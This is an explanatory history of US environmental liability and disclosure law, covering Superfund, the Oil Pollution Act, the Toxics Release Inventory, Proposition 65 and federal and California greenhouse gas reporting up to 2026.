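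Acton, Dixon and colleagues (1992) reported in *Superfund and Transaction Costs* that the transaction-cost share was only about 21 percent for a handful of very large industrial firms. They warned that the figures would not be accurate until more sites had reached the later stages, because legal work starts long before excavation. RAND expected a final figure of 23 to 31 percent. In return for these costs, the government spent less of its own money. By the mid-1990s, liable companies were carrying out nearly three-quarters of the detailed engineering studies for clean-ups.

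Small contributors also faced Superfund claims. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on procedure, found dry cleaners, hospitals and pizza parlours among the defendants. Many of them owed perhaps a few thousand dollars each, according to ACUS's *De Minimis Settlement Under Superfund* (1992). Large firms that had to pay for a whole site had a strong reason to bring them into the litigation. Amendments in 1986 encouraged the EPA to settle early with these minor contributors, and the settlements protected them from further suits.

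Pollution insurance nearly disappeared in the mid-1980s. Standard business policies had covered sudden and accidental pollution, and some judges stretched this to cover slow leaks. Only a few insurers sold separate cover for gradual pollution, and most of them had stopped by 1985. Around 1986 the industry rewrote its standard policy to exclude almost all pollution, much as some insurers have recently begun to exclude AI. Superfund was part of the reason. Insurers could hardly set a price when one customer might owe the cost of cleaning up an entire site, perhaps for dumping that had been legal when they sold the policy. But Superfund was not the only reason, because insurance for doctors, towns and day-care centres also became scarce or much more expensive in the same years, when interest rates were falling and reinsurers were pulling out.

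The shortage mattered because operating waste sites had to prove that they could pay for accidents, and most relied on insurance. In November 1985, about two-thirds of the country's land disposal sites for hazardous waste missed a deadline to certify that they met this requirement and were monitoring their groundwater. They had to close. Some could not find insurance at any price. Others were leaking or had never drilled monitoring wells, so the closures had some benefit. Pollution insurance returned in the 1990s as a specialist product, and insurers usually inspected the site first, as they should according to Shavell's argument about insurance.

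### Relief for lenders and buyers, and a new listing

Banks became nervous after an appeals court suggested in 1990 that a lender with enough influence over a borrower's waste could be liable as an operator. In 1996 Congress protected lenders that hold a mortgage but take no part in running the business, even if they later foreclose and resell. The protection led banks to lend on industrial land again. Its drawback is that a bank is safest from liability when it stays out of the borrower's affairs, whereas the Apex ruling made lenders more attentive to waste.

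Buyers had also been avoiding old industrial land, known as brownfields, and building on clean fields outside town instead. Under a 2002 law, a buyer who knows that land is polluted can escape Superfund liability by investigating the site before the purchase and then taking reasonable steps to stop any continuing leak. Inspections before such sales began to spread in the 1980s and are now routine. The threat of liability had created a private checking industry, as it did for share offerings after the BarChris ruling. The 2002 law also exempted firms that had sent tiny amounts of waste to a site before April 2001, in most cases under 110 gallons of liquid or 200 pounds of solids.

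Congress has never abandoned retroactive liability. When it considered a cut-off date in 1995, the Congressional Budget Office warned that the government might face a one-time bill of up to $6 billion if firms could recover what they had already spent. Congress did let the taxes on oil and chemicals that supplied the trust fund expire at the end of 1995, and general taxpayers gradually took over the cost of sites without a solvent owner. The taxes returned in 2022 and 2023.

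The most recent extension of Superfund came in 2024, when the EPA listed two PFAS chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous substances. The listing brought old contamination under Superfund and required companies to report releases of a pound or more within a day. These were the agency's first such designations since 1980, according to Kelley Drye's *PFOA and PFOS Are Upheld as CERCLA Hazardous Substances* (2026). The waste industry's trade association and the US Chamber of Commerce were among the groups that sued. They objected to the time allowed for comment and the analysis of costs, according to Quinn's *Judges reject waste sector challenge to EPA’s PFAS hazardous designation* (2026).

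A federal appeals court unanimously rejected the challenge to the EPA's PFAS Superfund rule on 18 August 2026. The Trump administration had defended the rule, although its predecessor wrote it. Borst's *DC Circuit upholds EPA 'forever chemicals' Superfund rule* (2026) calls the result a go-ahead to keep pursuing polluters. The ruling did not settle the liability of water utilities and landfills, which receive PFAS that other companies made. The EPA has promised not to pursue them, but it cannot stop a manufacturer from suing them for a share of the cleanup costs.

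### Oil: a cap, a certificate and a second hull

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of August 1990, which combined liability with substantive duties.

- **Liability.** The limit for large tankers rose from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton, a measure of a ship's size. For a ship of 95,000 tons, about the size of the Exxon Valdez, that meant $114 million instead of $14 million. The limit does not apply if the owner was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule, and states may set higher limits or none.
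- **Proof of ability to pay.** Any ship over 300 gross tons needs a certificate showing that its owner or a guarantor can pay up to the limit.
- **Design.** New tankers must have double hulls, so that a rock or another ship has to pierce two layers of steel before oil escapes. Owners had to retire or convert single-hulled tankers by 2015.
- **Preparation.** Tanker owners must have an approved plan for dealing with a spill. A trust fund paid for by a tax on oil covers costs above the limit.

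Shipowners predicted chaos. Shell said it would stop sending its own tankers to most American ports, and the mutual clubs that insure most of the world's ships refused to back the certificates because victims could sue a guarantor directly. But new specialist insurers stepped in before the deadline at the end of 1994, and oil kept arriving. A liability with a known limit is easier to insure than an unknown share of the cleanup costs at somebody else's landfill. However, the limit leaves a shortfall in accidents as large as the Alaska spill, which Exxon spent about $2 billion cleaning up.

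Oil spills in American waters fell after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but it is unclear how much of the decline the act caused. According to Coast Guard records, spills averaged more than 9 million gallons a year in the 1980s and about 2.5 million in the 1990s. The total fell from 7.9 million gallons in 1990 to 1.9 million in 1991. Double hulls cannot explain that sudden drop, because almost no tankers had them in 1991. The cause might have been the new liability, fear of becoming the next Exxon, or luck, since a single wreck can dominate a year's total, as the Exxon Valdez did in 1989. Spills had also been falling before the act, from 18 million gallons in 1984 to under 4 million in 1987, and large tanker spills worldwide had dropped from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about 9 in the 1980s.

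Two pieces of evidence suggest that the act still made a difference. Tankers worldwide lost nearly as much oil in the 1990s as in the 1980s, while the American total fell by roughly three-quarters. In 2011, Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin estimated that a double hull reduces the oil lost in an accident by 62 percent for tankers and 20 percent for barges. Their estimate covers the size of spills, not their number, so liability could also have helped by making owners choose better crews and routes. Nobody has convincingly separated the two effects, partly because other countries began requiring double hulls soon after the act.

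The act did much less for wells. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon blowout released about 134 million gallons into the Gulf of Mexico, some ten times the American total for 1989. The law capped damages for offshore rigs at $75 million, in addition to the full cost of cleanup. BP waived the cap and eventually paid more than $60 billion, which is more than a smaller operator could have paid. The government tightened its rules on well design in 2016 and loosened some of them in 2019.

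### Did liability bring rules with it?

Some waste rules came before Superfund. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 required the EPA to track hazardous waste from factory to disposal and to set standards for the sites that took it. The main rules took effect in November 1980, weeks before Superfund passed.

| | Hazardous waste | Oil from ships |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of spills | 1980 | 1970 |
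| Liability | 1980, with no cap on most clean-up costs | 1970, with a cap that rose sharply in 1990 |
| Rules on conduct | 1976, much stricter from 1984 | 1978, with double hulls from 1990 |
| Proof of ability to pay | Rules from 1982 for operating waste sites. None under Superfund itself | 1970, at a higher level from 1990 |
| What victims can claim | Clean-up costs they have paid. Claims for illness depend on state law | Clean-up costs, damaged property and lost earnings |

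Still, liability seems to have made the rules on waste stricter. By 1984 members of Congress could point to the growing list of Superfund sites and argue that legal landfills would be next. They also distrusted the EPA, whose former Superfund chief had just been convicted of perjury. The 1984 amendments required new landfills to have double liners and phased in a ban on burying untreated hazardous waste. If the EPA missed its final deadline for a treatment standard, the ban took effect anyway. Lawyers call such a clause a "hammer". Unlike under TSCA, delay hurt the companies, so they had a reason to want the standard finished.

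Liability also produced disclosure, partly by giving companies a cost to report. Accounting guidance issued in 1996 required them to record probable clean-up costs. Akey and Appel read the 1997 annual reports of more than 900 companies and found that 48 percent disclosed a continuing clean-up and 30 percent had set money aside in their accounts for environmental costs. The law that made factories report their emissions was part of the 1986 Superfund amendments, although a chemical disaster in India did more to bring it about than any waste dump.

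Superfund's weak point was that liable companies could not always pay. The law told the government to require companies in dangerous industries to prove they had funds for clean-ups, but it left the details and timing largely to officials, and the EPA issued no such rule for decades. Meanwhile, companies including Lyondell, Asarco and Chemtura went bankrupt owing the EPA billions of dollars for clean-ups, and the agency recovered only a fraction of its claims. After environmental groups went to court, the EPA decided in 2017 not to require proof of funds from hard-rock mines, and in 2020 it decided the same for chemical makers, oil refiners and power companies. It argued that modern rules and practices had already reduced the risk, so here existing duties became a reason not to strengthen liability. The Oil Pollution Act, by contrast, wrote its certificate requirement into the statute, and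 the Coast Guard can turn away a ship that arrives without one.

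## Factory emission reports, 1986 to 2009

Superfund makes companies pay to clean up waste they have already dumped, but it gave people living near a working factory no way to learn what the factory was still releasing. Congress gave them one in 1986, after the Bhopal disaster in India.

Early on 3 December 1984, a tank at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal released more than 30 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a gas that destroys the lungs. Early counts put the dead at 2,000 to 3,000, and later estimates are much higher. The company also made the gas at Institute, West Virginia. In September 1984, an internal memo had warned that a "runaway reaction" could burst the storage tanks there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waxman Hits Carbide on Leak Perils*. Congressman Henry Waxman gave the memo to reporters after Bhopal. In August 1985 the Institute plant leaked a different pesticide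 chemical, and more than a hundred people needed treatment. Managers had been slow to alert local authorities because they did not think the cloud would leave the site.

Liability brought little compensation to the victims of the Bhopal gas leak. An American judge sent their claims to India's courts in 1986, and Union Carbide settled in 1989 for $470 million, which left most of the injured with a few hundred dollars each.

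By February 1985, more than 40 American cities and about 20 states already had "right-to-know" laws that made firms list their chemicals for workers or the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Concern for Safety*. Business groups objected that the lists were expensive and could reveal trade secrets. That December, the House voted 212 to 211 to make polluters report their emissions publicly (League of Conservation Voters, *Superfund*). The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act became law in October 1986.

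### What a factory reports

The act made local committees plan for chemical accidents, but its best-known part is the Toxics Release Inventory, a yearly public record of what factories release. At first only manufacturers with ten or more full-time employees had to report. They filed a form for each listed chemical if they made or processed more than a threshold amount or used more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. The threshold for making or processing fell from 75,000 pounds for 1987 to 25,000 pounds for 1989. Congress took the list of more than 300 chemicals from New Jersey and Maryland, which already had reporting laws.

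Each form lists the pounds released in a year to air, water, land and underground wells, and the pounds sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. A furniture factory that uses 12,000 pounds of the solvent toluene to thin its varnish might report that 11,000 pounds evaporated and 1,000 pounds went to a waste firm. A competitor that uses 9,500 pounds and lets all of it evaporate files nothing, because the threshold applies to the amount used. Factories don't have to measure their emissions, since the law accepts reasonable estimates. A company can keep a chemical's name secret if it justifies the claim to EPA.

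The law also told the EPA to put the reports in a database that anyone could search by computer, which was unusual in 1986. Libraries held them on microfiche. Environmental groups and state and federal officials used the reports heavily, but few ordinary citizens did. Peach (1991), in *EPA's Toxic Release Inventory Program*, reported for the GAO that individuals made up 8 percent of the database's users in its first 15 months. In three counties with high emissions, more than half of the residents did not know that the data were public.

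### Did the first totals produce the 1990 air-toxics rules?

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and set limits that protected health with "an ample margin of safety". Twenty years later the agency had listed eight and written standards for seven. The first inventory figures, for 1987, showed 2.7 billion pounds of reportable chemicals released into the air that year.

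The National Wildlife Federation got an early copy of the data. In March 1989 its staff, Poje, Dean and Burke (1989), in *Danger Downwind*, called the existing programme "a total failure" and pointed out that only one of the seven regulated pollutants, benzene, was among the 25 that factories emitted most. In April, EPA (1989) published the national totals. Its administrator, William Reilly, said: "The data tell us that we need a new Clean Air Act." A week later the two main authors of the reporting law, Lautenberg and Florio (1989), in *Air Toxic Report*, gave local figures for the New York area, including more than 6 million pounds around a single exit of the New Jersey Turnpike. President George H. W. Bush announced a clean air bill in June and signed the finished law in November 1990. Its air-toxics title replaced the old system almost completely:

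| | Before 1990 | From 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Which pollutants | Those the EPA chose to list, eight in twenty years | 189 pollutants or groups named in the statute |
| How strict | Enough to protect health with an ample margin | For existing plants, at least the average of the best-performing 12 percent in the same category |
| When | No effective timetable | Standards for 40 categories of plant within two years and for all within ten |
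| If the EPA is late | The pollutant stays unregulated | The officials who write a plant's permit set an equivalent limit |

The last row works like the "hammer" in the 1984 waste law.

There is good evidence that people used the figures. Peach told the Senate that sponsors of the 1990 law had used them successfully to show that more pollutants needed regulation. James Hamilton's *Regulation through Revelation* (2005), a history of the inventory, also treats the clean air debate as one of the places where the figures mattered. According to Garrett and Winner's *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions* (1992), the figures changed many observers' belief that toxic emissions mainly affected a factory's own workers, whom workplace rules already protected. The 1990 law also drew on reporting. Its accident-prevention rules started from the list of extremely hazardous substances in the 1986 act, and a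 plant could put off the new standards by first cutting its emissions 90 percent below their level in 1987, the first year for which factories had reported.

But the campaign for air-toxics limits began before the data existed. Florio proposed limits in February 1985, in the same package as a disclosure law. In June 1985 the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Toxic Release Control Act of 1985* hearings considered a bill to control 85 air pollutants, three years before any factory filed a form. Bhopal was therefore a common cause of the reports and the rules, the same problem as with the dry cleaners and the fire.

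The old programme had also failed for a legal reason. If a carcinogen has no safe level, "an ample margin of safety" could mean zero emissions, which would have closed whole industries. In 1987 a court ruled that the EPA need not go that far, but could not consider cost when deciding what level was safe. Basing standards on the best existing equipment avoided having to decide what level was safe, and Congress had seen that approach work for water pollution. According to Hager (1989), even industry witnesses at a June 1989 hearing accepted that the existing rules were a problem, though they thought the proposed replacement too extreme.

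The clean air law as a whole owed more to acid rain and smog. Kilgore (1989), in *Muddling Through*, describes how regional disputes over both problems killed the 1988 bills. By 1989, George Mitchell, who sponsored the main Senate bill, had succeeded a coal-state senator as majority leader, and Bush had promised action where Ronald Reagan had resisted it. Garrett and Winner (1992), in *Legislative History of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*, show that Bush still threatened a veto over cost and that the risk remaining after plants installed the best equipment was among the most disputed points. Tonnages could not settle that dispute because nobody could confidently convert them into illnesses. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* put cancer deaths from air toxics at 1,000 to 3,000 a year in one paragraph and at 300 to 1,500 in the next.

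Without the inventory, Congress would probably still have passed a clean air law in 1990, and the law would probably have included some air-toxics rules. The inventory's figures made those rules harder to drop or weaken. This effect meets the definition of a ratchet used here, but it was weaker than the one that led to the law on foreign bribes, where the companies' own admissions created the case for legislation. Hardenbergh (2002), in *Air Toxics*, recorded that the EPA missed many of the new deadlines. The agency issued the last of the main standards around 2004.

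### States that required a plan

Several states went beyond reporting before the federal government did. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of July 1989 makes plants that use large amounts of listed chemicals pay a fee, report how much they use, and draw up a plan every two years for using less. A state-certified planner must approve the plan, but the plant doesn't have to carry it out. Congress and the EPA chose a voluntary approach. The EPA asked companies to cut releases and transfers of 17 priority chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. *The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990* (Grayson, 1992) describes this scheme as an outgrowth of the inventory data.

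Peach credits the data with helping to pass the laws in Massachusetts and Oregon. In Massachusetts the inventory can only have helped at the end, because campaigners and industry were already bargaining over the bill before the national totals came out.

Lori Bennear tested these laws in 2007. Fourteen states had adopted planning requirements, mostly in the 1990s, so Bennear could compare about 31,000 plants before and after their states acted, and with plants in states that never did. Plants that had to plan cut their reported releases more and made more changes to prevent waste, but the advantage faded after about six years. A plausible reason is that plants found the cheap fixes first, such as repairing a leaking valve or dropping an unneeded solvent, and had fewer left to find later.

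### Did reporting change what factories did?

According to EPA, manufacturers' reported releases fell by 46 percent, or about 1.5 billion pounds, over the first twelve years. It is hard to say how much of this decline the inventory caused, because every large manufacturer had to start reporting in the same year and nobody had comparable records from before 1987 or from the smaller plants that were exempt.

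Researchers therefore looked for effects that were larger for some companies than for others. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied 436 listed companies on the day in June 1989 when the EPA opened the full data to the public. He compared each share's movement that day with the movement predicted by its usual relation to the market. The companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value, and journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher emission figures. A weakness is that all the companies share one date, so any other news that hurt heavy industry that day would look like an effect of the inventory.

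In 1997, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen followed up on the 40 companies with the largest falls in share price, comparing their later emissions per dollar of revenue with those of others in the same industries. The 40 cut their emissions more. Managers seem to have responded to shareholders, but a company whose unusually bad first figure shocked investors might well have reported a lower one the next year anyway.

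Linda Bui's study of oil refineries, *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found a much smaller effect from disclosure. Refineries became much cleaner after 1987, but mainly as a by-product of ordinary limits on other pollutants. The fall in oil companies' share prices was not statistically significant. Refineries were cleaner in states with their own toxics rules, and Bui thinks that if the reports matter, it is most likely because state and local officials use them.

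Local pressure also mattered. Hamilton reported in 1999 that plants cut their airborne carcinogens more where they put more people at risk and where voter turnout was higher. In *Press and Leaks* (2012), Campa used data on 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 and found that plants with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their emissions and emitted less.

The best test of mandatory disclosure in this field concerns tap water. From the late 1990s, federal law made American water suppliers give customers a yearly water quality report that listed any breach of legal limits. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers had to mail it to every household, while smaller ones could use cheaper methods such as newspaper notices. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) compared 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. Those that had to mail the report reduced their violations by 30 to 44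 percent, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

Customers cannot easily switch water suppliers, so the effect probably came from embarrassment or from complaints to local politicians. The law already limited what the water could contain, so the reports could be checked against a standard and helped enforce a substantive duty. But some of the improvement may not be real. In a 2009 study with Katrina Jessoe, Bennear and Olmstead found that some Massachusetts suppliers ran extra tests for bacteria when early samples came back bad. Extra clean samples diluted the result, so a supplier could stay below the limit without cleaner water.

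### Estimates, and pounds as a measure of harm

Factories had similar freedom in how they estimated their releases. According to EPA's *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available* (1990), reported releases and transfers fell by almost 11 percent between 1987 and 1988, but better estimates and a better understanding of the rules accounted for over two-thirds of the drop at the ten plants with the largest reported decreases. Peach estimated that at least 36 percent of the plants that should have reported for 1988 had not. Of the more than 19,000 plants that did report, Peach found that EPA regional offices had checked the data at only 27.

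Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) looked for signs of false figures by comparing reported air emissions with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. Large reported cuts did not always show up in the readings. They also checked the first digits of the reported figures against Benford's law, a pattern found in many natural collections of numbers, in which about 30 percent begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent with a 9. People who make numbers up tend not to reproduce this pattern. Of the 12 chemicals studied, the reports for lead and nitric acid fitted it badly. Both are heavily regulated, so firms had more reason to understate them. Rounding and guesswork could also disturb the digits, so a bad fit does not prove dishonesty by itself.

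A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. In the first national totals, factories reported releasing 9.7 billion pounds of chemicals to water, and 95 percent of that was sodium sulfate. The EPA had already concluded that sodium sulfate was not significantly harmful and was about to take it off the list. Reilly warned that "Release does not equal exposure", but the inventory's rankings were based on pounds. A plant that replaced 10,000 pounds of methanol with 1,000 pounds of an arsenic compound would appear to have improved by 90 percent.

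The totals also depend on who has to report. For 1998 the EPA added seven industries, including power stations and metal mines, and the national figure almost tripled to 7.3 billion pounds, as EHS Today's *EPA Releases First-Ever Data On Toxic Emissions* reported. Nearly half of that came from metal mines, which must count the metals in the waste rock they move. The EPA later built a computer model that weights releases by toxicity and by the number of people nearby, which makes it a better guide to where the danger is than the totals.

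### Proposition 65: anyone can sue over a missing warning

In November 1986, a few weeks after the federal act, California's voters approved Proposition 65. It bans putting listed chemicals into sources of drinking water, but it is best known for the warnings it requires. A business with ten or more employees must give a "clear and reasonable" warning before it exposes anyone to a chemical on the state's list of substances that cause cancer or reproductive harm. The list now has about 900 entries. The business may skip the warning if it can show the exposure is low enough, which for a carcinogen means no more than one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime.

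Officials can enforce the law, but private plaintiffs bring most cases. Anyone may sue after giving 60 days' notice, even if they haven't been harmed. A court can impose penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and the plaintiff keeps a quarter of the penalties and can recover legal fees.

The burden of proof is the reverse of TSCA's. A company that sells an untested chemical in California has to defend the exposure in court if the chemical is on the state's list, so it benefits from a clear official threshold. The state has published safe levels for about 300 chemicals, far more than the EPA has restricted under TSCA, though a warning threshold is much easier to set than a ban.

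Some companies changed their products to avoid the label. Gillette took the solvent trichloroethylene out of Liquid Paper, its correction fluid, in 1989. In 2006 retailers settled a case over lead in cheap jewellery by agreeing to limits, and the legislature wrote those limits into state law the same year, so a lawsuit under a disclosure mandate led to a binding rule. More recently, researchers from the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley interviewed people at 32 manufacturers and retailers, and 78 percent said the law had led them to reformulate. That figure may be too high for companies in general, because those with good records may be more willing to be interviewed.

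The same lawsuits encourage businesses to warn when they don't need to. A sign costs almost nothing, while proving in court that an exposure is safe can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. So hotels, car parks and theme parks put up general warnings that visitors learn to ignore, much as Ben-Shahar and Schneider would predict. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when beans roast, and the state exempted coffee the next year. Federal courts have since blocked warnings on free-speech grounds where the science is in dispute, for glyphosate in 2023 and for acrylamide in food in 2025. Critics complain that lawyers' fees take most of the settlement money, but a weaker incentive to sue would also have given businesses less reason to reformulate their products.

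### The 2006 cut and its reversal

Companies had complained about the cost of the inventory for years. *Toxics Release Inventory* (Logomasini, 2010) cites estimates of up to nearly $1 billion a year, while the EPA's figure was closer to $150 million. In December 2006 the agency let more plants use a short form that names a chemical but gives no quantities. The limit for using it rose from 500 to 5,000 pounds of waste a year, of which the plant could release no more than 2,000 pounds directly.

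The EPA stressed that more than 99 percent of the pounds would still appear in detail. The GAO calculated that about 22,000 of nearly 90,000 detailed reports could disappear, that more than 3,500 plants would no longer have to report any quantities, and that the change would save around $6 million a year. Both calculations can be right, because the smaller plants account for few pounds. A family living beside one of those plants would still have lost the only public figures on it. The campaign group U.S. PIRG said in *Toxic Pollution and Health in US Communities* (2007) that the rule gave polluters a "free pass".

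Twelve states sued over the change, and in March 2009 Congress restored the old reporting limits in a spending law, through a provision written by Lautenberg, who had helped write the original act. The rollback had lasted little more than two years. By then environmental groups, state officials and researchers had come to depend on the data, so each had a reason to defend it. Congress had meanwhile ordered a similar register for greenhouse gases.

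| Question | Toxics Release Inventory | Proposition 65 |
|---|---|---|
| When did reporting begin? | July 1988, for 1987 releases | 1988, with the first warnings |
| When did the first binding duty come? | 1989 in Massachusetts, 1990 in federal law. Limits on a few air pollutants are older | The original measure banned discharges into drinking water |
| What event prompted it? | Bhopal, and a change of president and Senate leader | Polluted wells in California and distrust of state officials |
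| Did the reports contribute? | Yes, but acid rain, smog and the failure of the old programme also drove the 1990 law | Missing warnings led to suits, and some settlements set limits on content |
| Could victims sue? | Yes under state law for harm. Citizens can sue plants that fail to report, but since 1998 not over past lapses already corrected | Anyone can sue over a missing warning, but not under this law for illness |
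| Did the duty last? | Mostly. In 2025 President Trump gave dozens of coal and chemical plants two-year exemptions from newer air-toxics standards | Yes, with exemptions and court rulings against some warnings |

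## Climate reporting, 2006 to 2026

California's Global Warming Solutions Act of 2006 required the state's Air Resources Board to make large emitters report their greenhouse gas emissions every year, and to bring the state's total emissions back to their 1990 level by 2020. The act allowed the board to use a market to reach that target but did not require it to. Congress did not order a national register of greenhouse gases until December 2007.

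Refineries, power plants and factories filed their first reports in 2009, covering their 2008 emissions. In 2011 the board adopted a cap-and-trade programme, which became binding in January 2013. The state issues a limited number of allowances, each worth one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in another gas, and issues fewer over time. Firms must hand in an allowance for every tonne they emit. Firms that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare allowances to firms that can't.

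### Why a cap needs measured tonnes

A cement plant that emitted 500,000 tonnes in a year when allowances cost $30 each would owe the state $15 million worth of them. If it underreported by 10 percent, it would save $1.5 million, and 50,000 tonnes would enter the air on top of the cap. The Toxics Release Inventory could rely on rough estimates because errors affected only a factory's publicity, but underreporting saves money under a cap, so California requires emitters of 25,000 tonnes or more to hire an accredited outsider to verify their reports.

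Officials also need accurate emissions figures before they set the cap. The European Union started its carbon market in 2005 with allowances based largely on companies' own estimates. The first verified reports, in spring 2006, showed that governments had handed out more allowances than firms needed. The price fell from about €30 to less than half that within weeks, and by the end of 2007 an allowance was nearly worthless. California, which already had several years of reports, set its first cap about 2 percent below the emissions it expected for 2012.

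This was a planned ratchet. The case for a limit did not come from the reports, since the 2006 law already contained the target. But the board that collected the reports chose the cap and used them to design it. In 2010 voters rejected a ballot measure, paid for largely by Texas oil refiners, that would have suspended the law until unemployment fell. In 2017 legislators extended the programme to 2030 and, in return for industry's support, barred local air districts from setting their own carbon dioxide limits for plants in the programme. In 2025 they extended it to 2045. By then the auctions had raised more than $30 billion, and firms that had bought allowances had a reason to want them to keep their value.

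The cap's own effect on emissions is harder to determine. California met its 2020 target four years early, but allowances sold close to the state's minimum price for most of that time, which suggests that other policies, such as the requirement to buy renewable power, caused most of the reduction.

### Federal reports and the rules that came after

The EPA created its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program in 2009. Most facilities that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year must report, as must many fuel suppliers. Publishing the figures seems to have had some effect by itself. Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Jinghong Liang found that power plants in the programme cut their emissions per unit of electricity by about 7 percent. They also found that some owners had shifted output to smaller plants that did not report, so part of the improvement came from moving emissions out of the reported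 figures.

The reports did little to bring about the power-plant rules. Large power plants had already been measuring their carbon dioxide emissions since the 1990s, under the acid-rain part of the 1990 clean air law. The legal basis for the rules was the "endangerment finding" of December 2009, in which the EPA concluded that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The EPA based the finding on climate science, after the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the gases count as air pollutants.

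| Power-plant rule | What it required | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, existing plants | State plans for lower emissions, partly by replacing coal power with gas and renewables | The Supreme Court paused it in 2016 and ruled out the approach in 2022. The EPA had repealed it in 2019 |
| 2015, new plants | Limits on emissions per unit of electricity | The EPA proposed repeal in September 2026 |
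| 2019, existing coal plants | More efficient equipment | An appeals court threw it out in 2021 |
| 2024, coal and new gas plants | Capture of 90 percent of carbon dioxide at coal plants staying open past 2038 and at the busiest new gas plants | The EPA repealed most of it in September 2026 |

EPA (2026) claims that the latest repeal will save up to $310 billion and argues that carbon capture is not available at the scale the 2024 rule assumed. The 2015 rule for existing plants aimed to cut the industry's emissions to 32 percent below their 2005 level by 2030. That rule never took effect, but the industry reached the target around 2019, mainly because gas and renewables had become cheap.

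Methane is a better example of a ratchet. In 2022 Congress imposed a charge, starting at $900 a tonne, on oil and gas facilities that leak more than a set amount, and calculated it from the figures they were already reporting. Because field studies had found much more methane than companies reported, Congress also told the EPA to base the reports on better data. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that an analyst warned a trade group in 2023 that the new method would be a "major PR headache". In 2025 a consultant predicted that some companies' reported emissions would rise four to ten times. Early that year Congress had cancelled the EPA's rule for collecting the charge, and it then postponed the charge itself until 2034, before any company had paid.

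### Ending the reports

In September 2025 the EPA proposed to stop collecting greenhouse gas reports from 46 of its 47 source categories. E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (2026) explains that petroleum was the exception because Congress had required those reports by statute, though they too would pause until 2034. The EPA argued that it had used the data for past rules but that the data served no specific purpose under the Clean Air Act, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes to Repeal Most Greenhouse Gas Reporting Requirements* (2025). An agency that has stopped regulating a gas has less need for data on its emissions.

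About 8,200 entities report, according to *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program's Future* (2026) from NAM, the manufacturers' association. NAM had asked for a delay, and the EPA moved the deadline for 2025 emissions from March to 30 October 2026. But many of the companies that the repeal would free from reporting asked the agency to keep the programme, at least in part. Exporters use the figures to satisfy foreign governments and to show customers that American products have low emissions, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026). Companies that bury carbon dioxide have relied on the figures to claim tax credits. Oil and gas firms defended the programme in public while pressing the EPA to loosen its methane method so that their official figures would be lower, as Santarsiero shows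 from documents released under the Freedom of Information Act.

In August 2026 the repeal was still a proposal, and the EPA had signalled that it might postpone the deadline again. At least nine states use parts of the federal rule in their own programmes. California, New York, Colorado, Oregon and Washington protected theirs by adopting the text as it stood on a particular date. New Jersey did not, so its rules for gas utilities could become unworkable if the federal rule is repealed.

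The EPA rescinded the endangerment finding in February 2026, along with its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. States, cities and environmental groups sued within days. As of late July, the federal appeals court in Washington had not set a timetable for the main arguments, according to *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a blog post by a lawyer who supports the repeal. On 29 July, most of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause so that the EPA would redo part of its analysis. The rescission remains in effect for now, but no court has ruled on whether it was lawful.

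The EPA's retreat also complicates lawsuits. In 2011 the Supreme Court barred states from suing power companies over carbon dioxide under federal common law (rules made by judges), because Congress had given the EPA the job of regulating those emissions. The agency has now disclaimed much of that job. The Court is considering whether state and local governments can sue fossil fuel companies under state law instead. In Law360's *EPA's Climate Retreat Sidelined As Justices Weigh State Torts*, lawyers doubted that the EPA's retreat would sway the Court.

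### The SEC's rule and California's substitute

In March 2024 the SEC voted three to two to require climate information in the filings that listed companies already make. Nearly all of them would have had to describe material climate risks. Larger companies would also have had to report their Scope 1 emissions, which a company releases itself, and Scope 2 emissions, which come from producing the electricity and heat it buys, if these were material to investors. A dairy's Scope 1 emissions come from its boilers and lorries, and its Scope 2 emissions come from the power station that supplies its refrigerators. The SEC had dropped its earlier plan to cover Scope 3 emissions, which come from the rest of the supply chain. For a dairy, these include methane from the cows and are by far the largest share of its emissions.

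Within a month the SEC had suspended the rule while courts heard challenges from several sides. A new majority at the agency stopped defending it in March 2025. The appeals court then refused to decide the case until the SEC either defended the rule or reconsidered it, and on 29 May 2026 the agency proposed to rescind it in *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). Comments closed in August, and no company ever had to report under the rule.

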